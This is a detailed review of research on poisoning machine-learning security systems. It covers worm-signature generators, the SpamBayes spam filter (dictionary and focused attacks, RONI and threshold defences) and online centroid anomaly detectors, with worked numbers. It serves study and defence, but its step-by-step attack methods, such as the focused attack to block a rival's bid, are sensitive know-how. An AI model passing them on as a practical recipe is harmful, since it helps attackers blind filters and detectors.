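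Hamsa, a newer system that also produced conjunction signatures, resisted the random attack better than Polygraph because it stopped adding strings once a signature was specific enough. Its miss rate was 5%, compared with 70% for Polygraph. But an attacker who can also put *n* decoys into the pool can influence which strings Hamsa picks first and force it to relearn up to *n* times.

### The correlated outlier attack

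Red herrings do not work against Polygraph's Bayes signature. Its threshold depends on the innocuous pool, so useless strings that never occur in normal traffic only make the worm easier to catch. Against this learner, Newsome and colleagues instead used strings that occur in normal traffic, but rarely and always together. For example, one type of request might make up 5% of the traffic and contain ten strings that other requests lack. The attacker puts three of the ten, chosen at random, into each copy of the worm.

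Each string now occurs in 30% of the suspicious pool and 5% of the innocuous pool, so it multiplies the odds that a flow is a worm by six. (Multiplying these ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms.) An innocent request of that type contains all ten strings and scores 6¹⁰. A copy of the worm gets only 6³ from the planted strings, multiplied by 1/*q* for the strings it needs, where *q* is the share of innocuous traffic that contains those. The innocent request therefore scores higher than the worm whenever *q* is greater than 1/6⁷, or about one in 280,000. In the web traffic that Perdisci and colleagues collected, 7 of 100,459 harmless flows matched the pattern of their simulated worm, or about one in 14,000, which is well above that threshold.

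If these requests make up a larger share of the traffic than the permitted false alarm rate, Polygraph raises the threshold above them and misses every copy of the worm. If their share is smaller, it catches the worm but also blocks the requests. More samples do not help, since each new one has the same misleading mix of strings. Newsome and colleagues calculated the values for which the attack would succeed, but did not report testing it with a working worm, as they had for the random red herrings. The attacker also has to guess which strings occur together in traffic that may not be visible to them, although Newsome and colleagues found considerable room for error in the guess.

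An attacker who can add data to the innocuous pool does not have to guess. Polygraph's designers had proposed filling this pool with traffic recorded before the flaw was discovered. This keeps out the worm's essential strings, but a patient attacker can still send harmless requests containing ten invented strings before knowing of any flaw to exploit. When the attacker later finds one, the strings are already in the recording at roughly the frequency the attacker chose.

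### Allergy attacks

An attacker who chooses suitable strings can use the correlated outlier attack to block one type of legitimate request. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) introduced the term "allergy attack" for attacks with this purpose. The attacker gets the system to produce a signature for harmless traffic, and the filter then blocks the site's own visitors. The attack violates only availability, and the attacker does not need a working worm.

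An attacker could need very little access to corrupt Autograph's signatures. They could scan a few unused addresses to get classified as a scanner, and then send many ordinary requests for the page they wanted to block. Those requests would go into the suspicious pool, and the text they shared could become a signature. The attacker would have to do this from at least two addresses, because Autograph ignores content blocks that come from only one. Kim and Karp added that rule to exclude misconfigured computers. They also provided a blacklist of strings that Autograph must never use as signatures, but an administrator has to compile it from the bad signatures generated during a trial period.

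In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that allergy attacks would remain a problem even if every new signature were tested on a stored collection of normal traffic and rejected if it matched. They presented two more advanced attacks that this check cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. A general difficulty is that the collection may contain no requests for a rarely visited page, and cannot contain any for a page created after the traffic was recorded.

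### How many mistakes can an attacker force?

In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved lower bounds on the number of mistakes that any algorithm extracting byte patterns from samples must make against an adversary, however it chooses the patterns. This ruled out the possibility, raised by Hamsa's better results, that a cleverer learner of this type could escape these attacks altogether. The three researchers concentrated on conjunctions, but noted that the results also apply to more complex signatures such as regular expressions.

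A standard argument from learning theory shows how an attacker can force mistakes on any learner. Suppose a worm needs one string, and the learner knows only that it is one of 400 candidates. The attacker prepares a message that contains half of them. If the learner would block this message, the attacker makes it harmless, so the essential string must be in the other half. If the learner would let it through, the attacker makes it a worm, so the essential string must be in this half. The learner is wrong either way, and 200 candidates remain. The attacker can repeat this until one candidate is left, which takes at least eight rounds (log₂ 400, rounded down). The attacker must predict the learner's decisions, but a learner that decides at random will still make at least four mistakes on average.

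Eight samples is far fewer than the 400 that Polygraph's conjunction learner needed to get rid of 400 red herrings, so much of the learner's trouble came from its own method. In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues had suggested investigating Winnow, a learning algorithm with a proven limit on its mistakes. They also recommended analysing the vulnerable program as the worm attacks it, to find which bytes cause the break-in. This analysis can ignore red herrings because they have no effect on the program, but each monitoring point then has to run the vulnerable software, whereas a system like Polygraph only needs to see the traffic passing through a network gateway.

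## How could 1% of the messages disable a spam filter?

Newsome, Karp and Song speculated briefly that their correlated outlier attack on Polygraph might also work on spam filters. In a USENIX workshop paper in April 2008, Nelson and colleagues developed related attacks and tested them on a real filter, SpamBayes. They reported that an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make it useless. The figure is correct as a share of messages, but the attacker's messages were about 300 times as long as ordinary ones. Length helped so much because of how SpamBayes scores words.

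### From word scores to a label

SpamBayes started from a method that Paul Graham proposed in 2002 and Gary Robinson revised. As Robinson explains in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, the score of a word depends on the share of spam messages that contain it and the share of ham messages that contain it. The raw score is the spam share divided by the sum of the two, which in terms of message counts is

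*P*(*w*) = *N*_H · *N*_S(*w*) / [*N*_H · *N*_S(*w*) + *N*_S · *N*_H(*w*)]

Here *N*_S and *N*_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and *N*_S(*w*) and *N*_H(*w*) are the numbers that contain the word *w*. The raw score ranges from 0 for a word that occurs only in ham to 1 for a word that occurs only in spam. The formula compares the share of spam messages that contain *w* with the share of ham messages that do, so the filter does not lean towards spam when a person receives far more spam than ham.

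Raw scores are unreliable for rare words. A word that has occurred once, in a spam message, would get a score of 1, although a single message proves very little. Robinson therefore mixes the raw score with a prior assumption:

*f*(*w*) = [*s* · *x* + *N*(*w*) · *P*(*w*)] / [*s* + *N*(*w*)]

*N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, *x* is the score assumed for a word that hasn't appeared in training, and *s* is the weight of this assumption, measured in messages. Robinson suggests starting with *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. The word that has occurred in one spam message then gets a score of 0.75.

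To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent tests:

*H* = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log *f*(*w*))

*S* = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log [1 − *f*(*w*)])

*I* = (1 + *H* − *S*) / 2

The function χ²₂ₙ gives the probability that a chi-square variable with 2*n* degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of words, falls below the value in brackets. Several scores near 0 make the sum of logarithms strongly negative, which brings *H* close to 0. *H* is therefore small when a message contains many words typical of ham, and *S* is small when it contains many words typical of spam. The calculation uses both because scores near 1 have little effect on *H*. The final score *I* runs from 0 for clear ham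 to 1 for clear spam.

If a message contains strong evidence both that it is spam and that it isn't, *H* and *S* are both near 0 and *I* is about 0.5. Robinson's example is a spam message that somebody forwards to a friend during a conversation about spam. Tim Peters (2003), in *How low can you go?*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, considered this a dramatic improvement on Bayesian combining, which tended to produce absurdly confident scores in such cases, whether or not they were right.

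By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if *I* is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure if it is in between.

### What 101 messages do to one word

Suppose an engineering firm has a training set of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "turbine" occurs in ten of the ham messages and none of the spam. Its raw score is 0, and its smoothed score is about 0.05. An attacker now sends 101 messages that contain "turbine", and the firm trains on them as spam. The raw score becomes

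5,000 × 101 / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 10) ≈ 0.91

and the smoothed score is about 0.90. A word from the firm's own business now counts as strong evidence of spam.

Words that are common in ham are harder to shift. If a word occurs in 1,000 ham and 200 spam messages, the same attack only raises its raw score from 0.17 to 0.23. Words missing from the training set are the easiest to shift. They start at 0.5, so SpamBayes ignores them, but the attack raises their score to 0.995. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (2004), Skip Montanaro doubted a report that spammers could get past SpamBayes by adding common dictionary words, because most such words should score between 0.4 and 0.6 and have no effect. His argument was reasonable for evasion, but a poisoner can move many of these words out of the ignored range.

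The effect on a whole message depends on how many of its words the attacker has included. Take a short message whose only informative words are three like "turbine", each of which occurred in ten ham messages and no spam:

| Words included in the attack | *H* | *S* | *I* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.003 | Ham |
| One | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.25 | Unsure |
| Two | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 | Unsure |
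| Three | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | Spam |

A single word is enough to move this message out of the ham category, but not to get it labelled spam. For a longer message with more evidence of ham, the attacker would need to include more words.

### Early attempts at "Bayesian poisoning"

Filter makers had argued for years before 2008 about whether such attacks worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that their opinions matched the type of filter they made. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software and Paul Graham, whose filters were Bayesian, thought it didn't. People also confused the argument by using "poisoning" for any attempt to mislead a filter with extra words, including plain evasion.

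One of the studies that Graham-Cumming reviewed did involve corrupted training data. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested a filter. Its precision, the share of messages labelled spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested that a filter should ignore common words, which an attacker can easily guess, or move their scores towards 0.5.

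Graham-Cumming then tried his own poisoning attack, intended to get spam delivered. He sent a filter messages that had genuine spam headers and a single invented word, such as "HLAHEJGE", as their text. The filter classified them as spam and trained on them. Each message raised the filter's count of spam messages but not its count for any word in the text of real spam, so the scores of all those words fell slightly. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", and recommended retraining filters regularly.

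Nelson and colleagues needed far fewer messages than Graham-Cumming because they raised the scores of specific words. An attacker can raise the score of every word in a message at once, while each of Graham-Cumming's messages diluted the evidence only slightly.

### The dictionary attack

The Berkeley attacker cannot freely choose headers, which is a real handicap because SpamBayes also uses words and other tokens from them. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, its developers found that a filter could do very well using only headers or only message text. An attack on the words in the text therefore leaves some of the filter's evidence intact.

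Nelson and colleagues represented the attacker's knowledge as a list of each word's probability of occurring in the next legitimate message. The attacker wants to write the attack message that most raises the legitimate message's expected spam score. In SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding a word therefore never hurts the attacker and may help.

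An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should ideally send a message containing every possible word. That is impossible, but a dictionary of the victim's language is a fair approximation, and sending one is called the dictionary attack. If the attacker knows exactly what the next message will say, the attack needs only the words of that message and is called the focused attack. Most real attackers would know something in between. Nelson and colleagues expected that one could work out the best message of limited length for such an attacker, but left that for future work.

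They tested the attack on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 messages based on email from the energy company Enron, with spam added. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam, and compared two word lists. The Aspell list was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. The Usenet list contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of newsgroup posts, including slang and common misspellings. About 61,000 words were on both lists.

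With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the final training set, the Usenet attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell attack did less damage even though its list was longer, because many words used in email are not in a dictionary. The attacker only needed to know that the victims wrote in English, since neither list was tailored to Enron.

Barreno and colleagues later reported what happened to legitimate mail in smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1% is roughly ten attack messages:

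| Attack | Labelled ham | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell list | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The poisoned filters caught more spam than before, about 98% or more instead of 80%, because they scored almost every message as more likely to be spam. But a firm would have little use for a filter that put a quarter of its legitimate mail in the spam folder.

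### How much is 1%?

Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that the number of messages alone doesn't fully describe the attack. With 204 attack messages, 2% of the total, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original 10,000 messages combined, and the Aspell attack contained seven times as many. The original messages must therefore have averaged about 290 tokens, compared with 90,000 in each Usenet attack message. Even at 1%, the attack messages contained roughly three quarters of all the text in the training set.

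SpamBayes counts how many messages contain each word, so an attacker has no reason to keep messages short. A message with 90,000 different words adds one to the spam count of each of them, while an ordinary message does this for only a few hundred. The number of attack messages determines how far each score moves, and their length determines how many scores move. The 1% figure is therefore meaningful for the algorithm, but it understates how conspicuous such long messages are.

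A message containing a list of 90,000 words takes up several hundred kilobytes. An administrator who sorted the week's mail by size would find a hundred such messages at the top, and anybody who opened one would see that it was not ordinary spam. This makes it doubtful that the number of messages is more visible than the number of tokens, as Nelson and colleagues argued, though their argument holds better for an automatic process that only counts messages.

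In his dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) added an attack with a shorter list of 25,000 Usenet words and again found that 101 messages were enough to make the filter unusable. Each message would still be almost 90 times as long as the average message in the corpus.

The attack may also work on BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin, which use much the same method as SpamBayes and differ mainly in how they split a message into tokens. Nelson and colleagues did not test it on either. SpamAssassin also combines its learner with other ways of recognising spam, so poisoned scores would not necessarily determine how it classifies a message.

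### The focused attack

A contractor bidding for a job might want to stop the customer from receiving a rival's offer. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees, along with other words likely to appear in a bid. Bids often follow a common template, which makes these words easier to guess. If the customer trains the filter on these messages as spam, the rival's offer may end up in the spam folder. The rest of the customer's mail arrives much as before, so nobody has an obvious reason to suspect the filter.

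Nelson and colleagues randomly chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and simulated an attacker who guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. The training set held 5,000 messages, half of them spam. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the label changed for 60% of the targets. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but they are 6% of 5,000. In a separate test with 100 attack messages and a 50% chance of guessing each word, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

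Partial guesses work because a guessed word's spam score typically rises a great deal, while a missed word's score falls only slightly. It falls at all because the attack messages add to the total amount of spam without containing that word. Graham-Cumming needed hundreds of thousands of messages to exploit this same weak dilution.

Twenty targets are few, and "changed class" can mean either spam or unsure. Barreno and colleagues separated the two in a later test with 35 targets, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages and attack messages making up 1% of the training data:

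| Share of the target's words guessed | Target labelled ham | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

At 30%, the filter marked nearly all the changed messages as unsure rather than spam. Some email programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, which users check from time to time, and others leave them in the inbox. If the contractor had only a rough guess at the rival's offer, the customer would therefore often still find it, and the plan would fail. To get the offer into the spam folder most of the time, the contractor would have to know most of its words, which is plausible for a form letter but less so for a confidential bid.

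Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, later took up the use of spam filters to manipulate online elections.

### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before adding a message to the training set, the defender trains one small filter with it and another without it, then compares them on messages with known labels. If the new message makes the filter noticeably worse, the defender leaves it out.

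In the 2008 version, each small filter learned from 20 messages and then classified 50 others, and the defender repeated this with five random samples. A small training set helps because one message has more influence among 20 than among 10,000. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly labelled ham messages by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4, so a cut-off between these values caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

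The gap was encouraging but not very wide. Even an ordinary spam message reduced the number of correct answers by more than four in a test of 50, which suggests that a filter trained on 20 messages is unstable. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and planned a larger one.

Barreno and colleagues reported that larger test in 2010, with training and test samples of 100 messages each. They also set the cut-off in a more principled way. They measured the effect of 50 messages from the existing training set and rejected any new message that fell more than three standard deviations below the median. RONI again caught every dictionary message, this time by a wide margin, since all of them were more than five standard deviations from the median. It also rejected 2.8% of harmless ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam. A filter trained on the remaining messages recognised slightly less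 ham, 95% instead of 97%, but more spam, 87% instead of 80%, apparently because some of the honest messages had made spam harder to recognise.

RONI did much worse against the focused attack. It rejected only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. In the latter case, the defence raised the share of targets labelled ham from 0% to 21%, so about four in five attacks still succeeded. A focused attack targets one future message, which is not among the messages the defender uses to test the filter. More test messages would help only if some resembled the target.

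RONI also has practical drawbacks. In these experiments it made training about a hundred times slower, although the researchers had not optimized their program. It may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because they look unlike the spam the filter knows and may share words with legitimate mail. The filter would then adapt more slowly to new spam, which defeats the purpose of retraining it. The defender also needs an initial set of correctly labelled messages, and the comparison becomes less reliable if the attacker has already contaminated that set.

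### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poisoned messages in the training set and changing the filter's score thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it tends to raise the scores of spam as well. If spam still scores higher than legitimate mail, new thresholds could separate the two again.

To find these thresholds, they trained a filter on half of the training set and used it to score the other half. For any possible threshold *t*, they calculated

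*g*(*t*) = (spam scoring below *t*) / (spam scoring below *t* + ham scoring above *t*)

At a very low threshold, almost no spam scores below it and almost all ham scores above it, so *g* is near 0. At a very high threshold, *g* is near 1. They replaced the 0.15 threshold with the one where *g* was 0.05, and the 0.9 threshold with the one where *g* was 0.95. They also tried *g* values of 0.10 and 0.90, which narrowed the range of scores classified as unsure.

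In the dictionary attack experiment, the filter with dynamic thresholds never labelled ham as spam, however many attack messages there were, and it labelled only a moderate amount of ham unsure. But at 1% poisoning it labelled almost all spam unsure, so it had nearly stopped identifying spam. If the email program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, a spammer who wants people to see advertisements still succeeds. The paper's conclusion counts dynamic thresholds among its "two successful defenses", which is too generous.

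### Getting spam into the inbox

Both 2008 attacks made a filter reject legitimate mail. In 2009, *Misleading Learners*, a follow-up chapter by Nelson and colleagues, added an attack that makes SpamBayes deliver the attacker's spam. Barreno and colleagues noted that having attack messages labeled as ham, which the 2008 paper had ruled out, would help an attacker get spam delivered but would add little to an attack on legitimate mail.

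Nelson called this the pseudospam attack in his dissertation. He measured how many of the attacker's messages reached the inbox after the filter had trained on the poison as ham. He also tested what happens when the victim labels the poison as spam, and reported a surprising increase in misclassified ordinary spam. One possible reason is dilution, as in Graham-Cumming's experiment, because extra spam messages without the usual spam words lower those words' scores.

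### Replies on the SpamBayes mailing list

Justin Mason, one of the three people behind the 2004 experiment with common words, posted the abstract of the Berkeley paper to the SpamBayes mailing list on 20 April 2008. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) thought the attack was very similar to the one in his own report, and said he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He still thought RONI might be worth adding to SpamBayes, and asked how large the attack messages had to be. If they were very large, he suggested, limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message might help.

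Amedee Van Gasse (2008) replied a week later that people who train filters by hand already did something like RONI, "just intuitively". Nelson and colleagues had left such manual checks out of their paper. Someone who opens each message would easily spot a list of 90,000 words. A focused attack message is harder to spot, because it can be an ordinary spam message with a few paragraphs about a rival's products.

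Mason's point about real spammers fits what other filter authors reported at the time. A month before the workshop, Zdziarski (2008) wrote in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that adding random words had been a waste of spammers' time. They had found it too difficult "to attack mathematics" and turned to the parser, the part of a filter that splits a message into words, for example by putting their text into images. This does not contradict the Berkeley experiments, which showed what spammers could have done, not what they were doing. Nelson later published four real emails that looked suspiciously like dictionary or focused attacks. They advertised nothing, and three consisted largely of rare words that the filter would probably have associated with spam after training. It is unclear whether the senders meant to poison a filter.

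Limiting the number of tokens learned from each message would have forced the dictionary attack to use many more messages. If SpamBayes learned from only 300 tokens per message, roughly the average length in the Berkeley experiments, an attacker would need 300 messages to cover the 90,000 Usenet words once. To include every word 101 times, as in the headline result, the attacker would need about 30,000 messages, three times the size of the original training set. The limit would do little to stop a focused attack, because the words of one expected email will usually fit into a single message.

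## How far can an attacker shift what an anomaly detector regards as normal?

The SpamBayes experiments measured the damage that specific attacks did to one filter, and a cleverer attacker might have done more. For one simple kind of anomaly detector, researchers calculated the furthest that any attacker could shift what the detector classifies as normal. This limit depends mainly on how the detector discards old data and what share of the new data comes from the attacker.

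### A centre and a radius

The centroid detector represents each input as a list of numbers, such as how often each sequence of three bytes occurs in a web request. It computes the mean of its past data, called the centroid *c*. It accepts a new input *x* if the distance between *x* and *c* is at most a fixed radius *r*, and flags it otherwise. The accepted region is a ball around *c*, or a circle if each input has only two numbers.

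This method is crude but very fast. Kloft and Laskov mention speeds of over three gigabits per second on suitable hardware, and uses ranging from intrusion detection to monitoring jet engine vibrations. A designer can also replace ordinary distances with a kernel function, a different measure of similarity that lets the detector enclose irregular regions. Kloft and Laskov's main results also hold for this version.

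When the detector learns online, it recalculates the centroid after every input it accepts. It does not learn from inputs it has flagged, since otherwise an attacker could send the same exploit repeatedly until the centroid had moved close enough to accept it. The radius stays fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov warn that attackers could also poison a radius learned from the data.

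### Dragging the centroid

Suppose an attacker has an exploit, *A*, that lies outside the accepted region. The attacker sends a harmless input just inside the edge of the region, on the line from the centroid to *A*. The detector accepts it, and the centroid moves slightly towards *A*. The accepted region moves with the centroid, so the attacker can place the next input a little further out. After enough steps the region contains *A*, and the attacker sends the exploit.

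Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the relative displacement, which is how far the centroid has moved towards *A*, in units of the radius:

*D*ᵢ = (*c*ᵢ − *c*₀) · *a* / *r*

Here *c*₀ is the original centroid, *c*ᵢ is the centroid after *i* attack points, and *a* is a vector of length 1 pointing from *c*₀ to *A*. An exploit four radii from the original centroid requires a displacement of 3, because the region already extends one radius in that direction.

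The best place for an attack point is on the edge, directly towards *A* from the centroid. The detector learns only from points within *r* of the centroid, and only the part of a point's offset from the centroid that lies in the direction of *A* helps the attacker. That part is at most *r*, and only a point in this position reaches the maximum.

### A detector that never forgets

If the detector started with *n* points and keeps everything it accepts, each new point has less influence than the last. The *i*-th attack point is one of *n* + *i*, so it moves the centroid by only 1/(*n* + *i*) of a radius. Adding up the steps gives

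*D*ᵢ = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

and solving for *i* gives the number of points the attacker needs:

*i* ≥ *n*(e^*D* − 1)

With 1,000 initial points, a displacement of 1 takes at least 1,719 attack points, and a displacement of 3 takes at least 19,086. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph proved this exponential bound in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later gave another proof.

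However, the same mathematics applies to honest data. A detector that has learned from a million requests will hardly respond to the next thousand, even if the website has changed and all its visitors now behave differently. Kloft and Laskov therefore thought the result had little practical use.

### A detector with a fixed window

The obvious remedy is to keep only *n* points and discard one whenever a new one comes in. Kloft and Laskov compared four rules for choosing which one to discard:

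- Average-out removes the equivalent of one point located at the current mean. The detector then only has to store the centroid.
- Random-out removes a point at random.
- Oldest-out removes the point that has been there longest.
- Nearest-out removes the point most similar to the new one.

Average-out is the easiest to analyse. Each attack point has the same weight, 1/*n*, however many came before it, so it moves the centroid by 1/*n* of a radius. After *i* attack points the displacement is *i*/*n* radii, so a displacement of *D* radii takes *nD* points. With a window of 1,000, a displacement of 3 radii takes 3,000 points instead of more than 19,000. Random-out gives the same result on average.

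Kloft and Laskov treat oldest-out as a similar case, because the attacker knows in advance which point the rule will remove, but their update formula gives a faster attack for this rule. The rule first removes legitimate points near the original centre, well behind the moving centroid, which pushes the centroid further forward. With a window of 1,000, a displacement of 3 takes only about 1,700 attack points.

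Nearest-out looks safer because an attack point that replaces an almost identical old point barely changes the mean. The attacker therefore needs a position within the accepted region that is as far as possible ahead of the nearest old point. To find it, Kloft and Laskov divided the space into cells, each containing the positions closest to one old point. They calculated the best position in each cell and used the best of these.

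Simulations of this attack used windows of 100 random points, each made up of 2 to 100 numbers (dimensions). In every case, the displacement grew steadily with the number of attack points. In two dimensions, it grew about as slowly as for a detector that keeps all its data, at least over the 500 attack points tested. In 100 dimensions, it grew even faster than under average-out.

A rough calculation explains the difference. If *n* cells of equal size fill a ball of radius *r* in *d* dimensions, each has 1/*n* of the ball's volume and so a radius of about

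*r* · *n*^(−1/*d*)

For 100 points in two dimensions, the nearest old point is a tenth of *r* away. This distance rises to three quarters of *r* in 16 dimensions and about 95% of *r* in 100 dimensions, so discarding the nearest old point offers little protection in high dimensions.

Web traffic has many dimensions. There are 256³, or about 17 million, possible three-byte sequences, although most never occur or occur only together with others. Kloft and Laskov found that 250 dimensions were enough to capture 99% of the variation among 1,000 web requests. They estimated that this is still enough for an attack on nearest-out to progress almost as fast as one on average-out.

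### An attacker who supplies only part of the data

These calculations assume that every new point comes from the attacker. On a working website, the detector also learns from ordinary visitors' requests. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) models this by having each new point come from the attacker with probability *ν* and from an honest source otherwise. The honest points are centred on the original centroid, so they pull the centroid back, and they pull harder the further it has moved.

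Under average-out, the expected displacement changes with each new point by

[*ν* − (1 − *ν*)*D*] / *n*

The first term is the attacker's push of one radius, multiplied by the attacker's share. The second is the pull of the honest points, which lie on average *D* radii behind the centroid. The two are equal when

*D* = *ν* / (1 − *ν*)

The expected displacement approaches this value but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can expect to shift the centroid by at most about a twentieth of a radius, and one who supplies half can expect to shift it by at most one radius. The length of the window affects only how quickly the centroid approaches this limit. Kloft and Laskov rightly regard this as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, which an attacker can overcome with enough patience.

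By the same formula, an attacker needs a share *D*/(1 + *D*) of the data to achieve a displacement of *D*. Kearns and Li had proved a bound of the same form for learning from labelled examples. The following table compares the three results for 1,000 initial points or a window of 1,000 points.

| Displacement needed | Attack points if all data is kept | Attack points with a fixed window (average-out) | Share of data needed if honest points also arrive |
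|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

### Limiting the false alarms

The guarantee so far assumes, unrealistically, that the detector learns from every honest point even after the accepted region has moved. In practice the detector would flag and ignore honest points outside the region, so they would no longer pull the centroid back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data would rise. Once the displacement exceeds 2, the accepted region no longer overlaps with the original one, so every honest input sets off an alarm and the detector learns only from the attacker's data.

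This much disruption is at least easy to notice. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a limit, *α*, on the share of honest inputs that the detector may flag. If false alarms exceed the limit, the detector returns to a safe earlier state. In the Kloft and Laskov technical report, it also stops learning for a while. The expected displacement then stays below

[*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)] / [(1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*)]

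This bound is only slightly higher than the previous one if *α* is small. For an attacker who controls 10% of the data, a false-alarm limit of 0.5% raises the maximum from 0.111 to 0.117 radii.

If the operator sets the limit on the false-alarm rate too low, ordinary fluctuations will keep switching off the updates, and if it is too high, an attack may succeed before anybody reacts. Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% reasonable for their data. They suggested that the detector not learn from new data until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, for example after 24 hours. But the operator also has to know which alarms are false. This was easy in the experiments because the researchers had set aside 500 requests they knew to be harmless.

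### Real exploits against a web server

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on web traffic they had recorded over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a research institute in Berlin. They used 2,950 of the requests and 69 attack instances in 20 classes, generated with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into.

In theory, the attacker can choose any point in the accepted region, but a real attacker has to send an actual request. Finding the request that best matches a given set of three-byte counts is computationally hard. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of ordinary requests in suitable proportions. An attacker could hide the result in the body of a type of request that normally has none, since the server ignores that body. The drawback is that the request is long, as are the emails in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

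Kloft and Laskov attacked a nearest-out detector with a window of 250 requests, assuming that the attacker supplied all the new data. For one exploit from each of the 20 classes, they counted the attack points needed before the detector accepted it. The attacker had to overwrite between 0 and 35% of the initial points according to the technical report, or 2 to 35% according to the journal version, so the hardest case took fewer than 90 requests. The centroid moved only about half as fast as theory predicts for average-out, which they attribute to the approximations, but the slower movement hardly helped the defender.

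The attacks succeeded so quickly because the exploits were already close to the accepted region. In a separate calculation with 1,000 training requests, the typical distance from an exploit to the edge of the region ranged from 0.058 radii for an attack on a mail server's administration page to 0.179 radii for one on Microsoft's web server. At such short distances, an exponential bound is almost the same as a linear one. As the first row of the table shows, a detector that kept all its data would force the attacker to send only about 10% more points. Nelson and Joseph's bound is reassuring for exploits several radii away, but this collection contained none.

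The attacker's share of the traffic mattered much more. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the smallest share with which an exploit could succeed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, and was above 13% for 15 of the 20 classes. They checked these values by simulating attacks on an average-out detector. The Microsoft exploit, with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the data and failed at 14%. The mail server exploit, with a predicted minimum of 5.5%, succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

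Kloft and Laskov thought generating this much traffic on a highly visible site would be extremely expensive. That is plausible for a site with millions of visitors, but most sites are much smaller. A share of 15.2% means about 180 attack requests for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and anyone with a laptop could send enough to reach that share on a site with a few thousand requests a day.

### Conditions of the guarantee

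The bound on displacement assumes that the detector starts from clean data, that the honest points are independent of each other, and that their distribution does not change during the attack. To prove the version with a false-alarm limit, Kloft and Laskov also assumed that the honest data are symmetrical along the attack direction. This symmetry may not hold for some kernels, although the bounds still fitted their experiments well.

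The most awkward assumption is that honest data stays the same, since detectors are retrained because it changes. If ordinary traffic drifts towards the exploit, the attacker has less to do. Drift also means that reverting to an earlier safe state may restore an outdated model. The attacker's share of the data also has to stay below the limit at all times, not just on average. An attacker who supplies 3% of a day's requests might supply 30% of those between three and four in the morning. If the window covers only an hour or so, that 30% has to be below the limit.

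The bound applies to the expected displacement, so the centroid may by chance move somewhat further, although this becomes unlikely with a large window. In the defender's favour, the analysis assumes an unrealistically strong attacker, who knows the exact position of the centroid at every step and can send any point in the accepted region, including points that correspond to no valid request.

Another possible defence is to clean the data before the detector learns from it. In 2008, Cretu and colleagues proposed training many small models on different parts of the data and removing whatever some of them flagged as abnormal. Kloft and Laskov objected that in an online version of this scheme, an attacker who knows the small models can send points that all of them accept.

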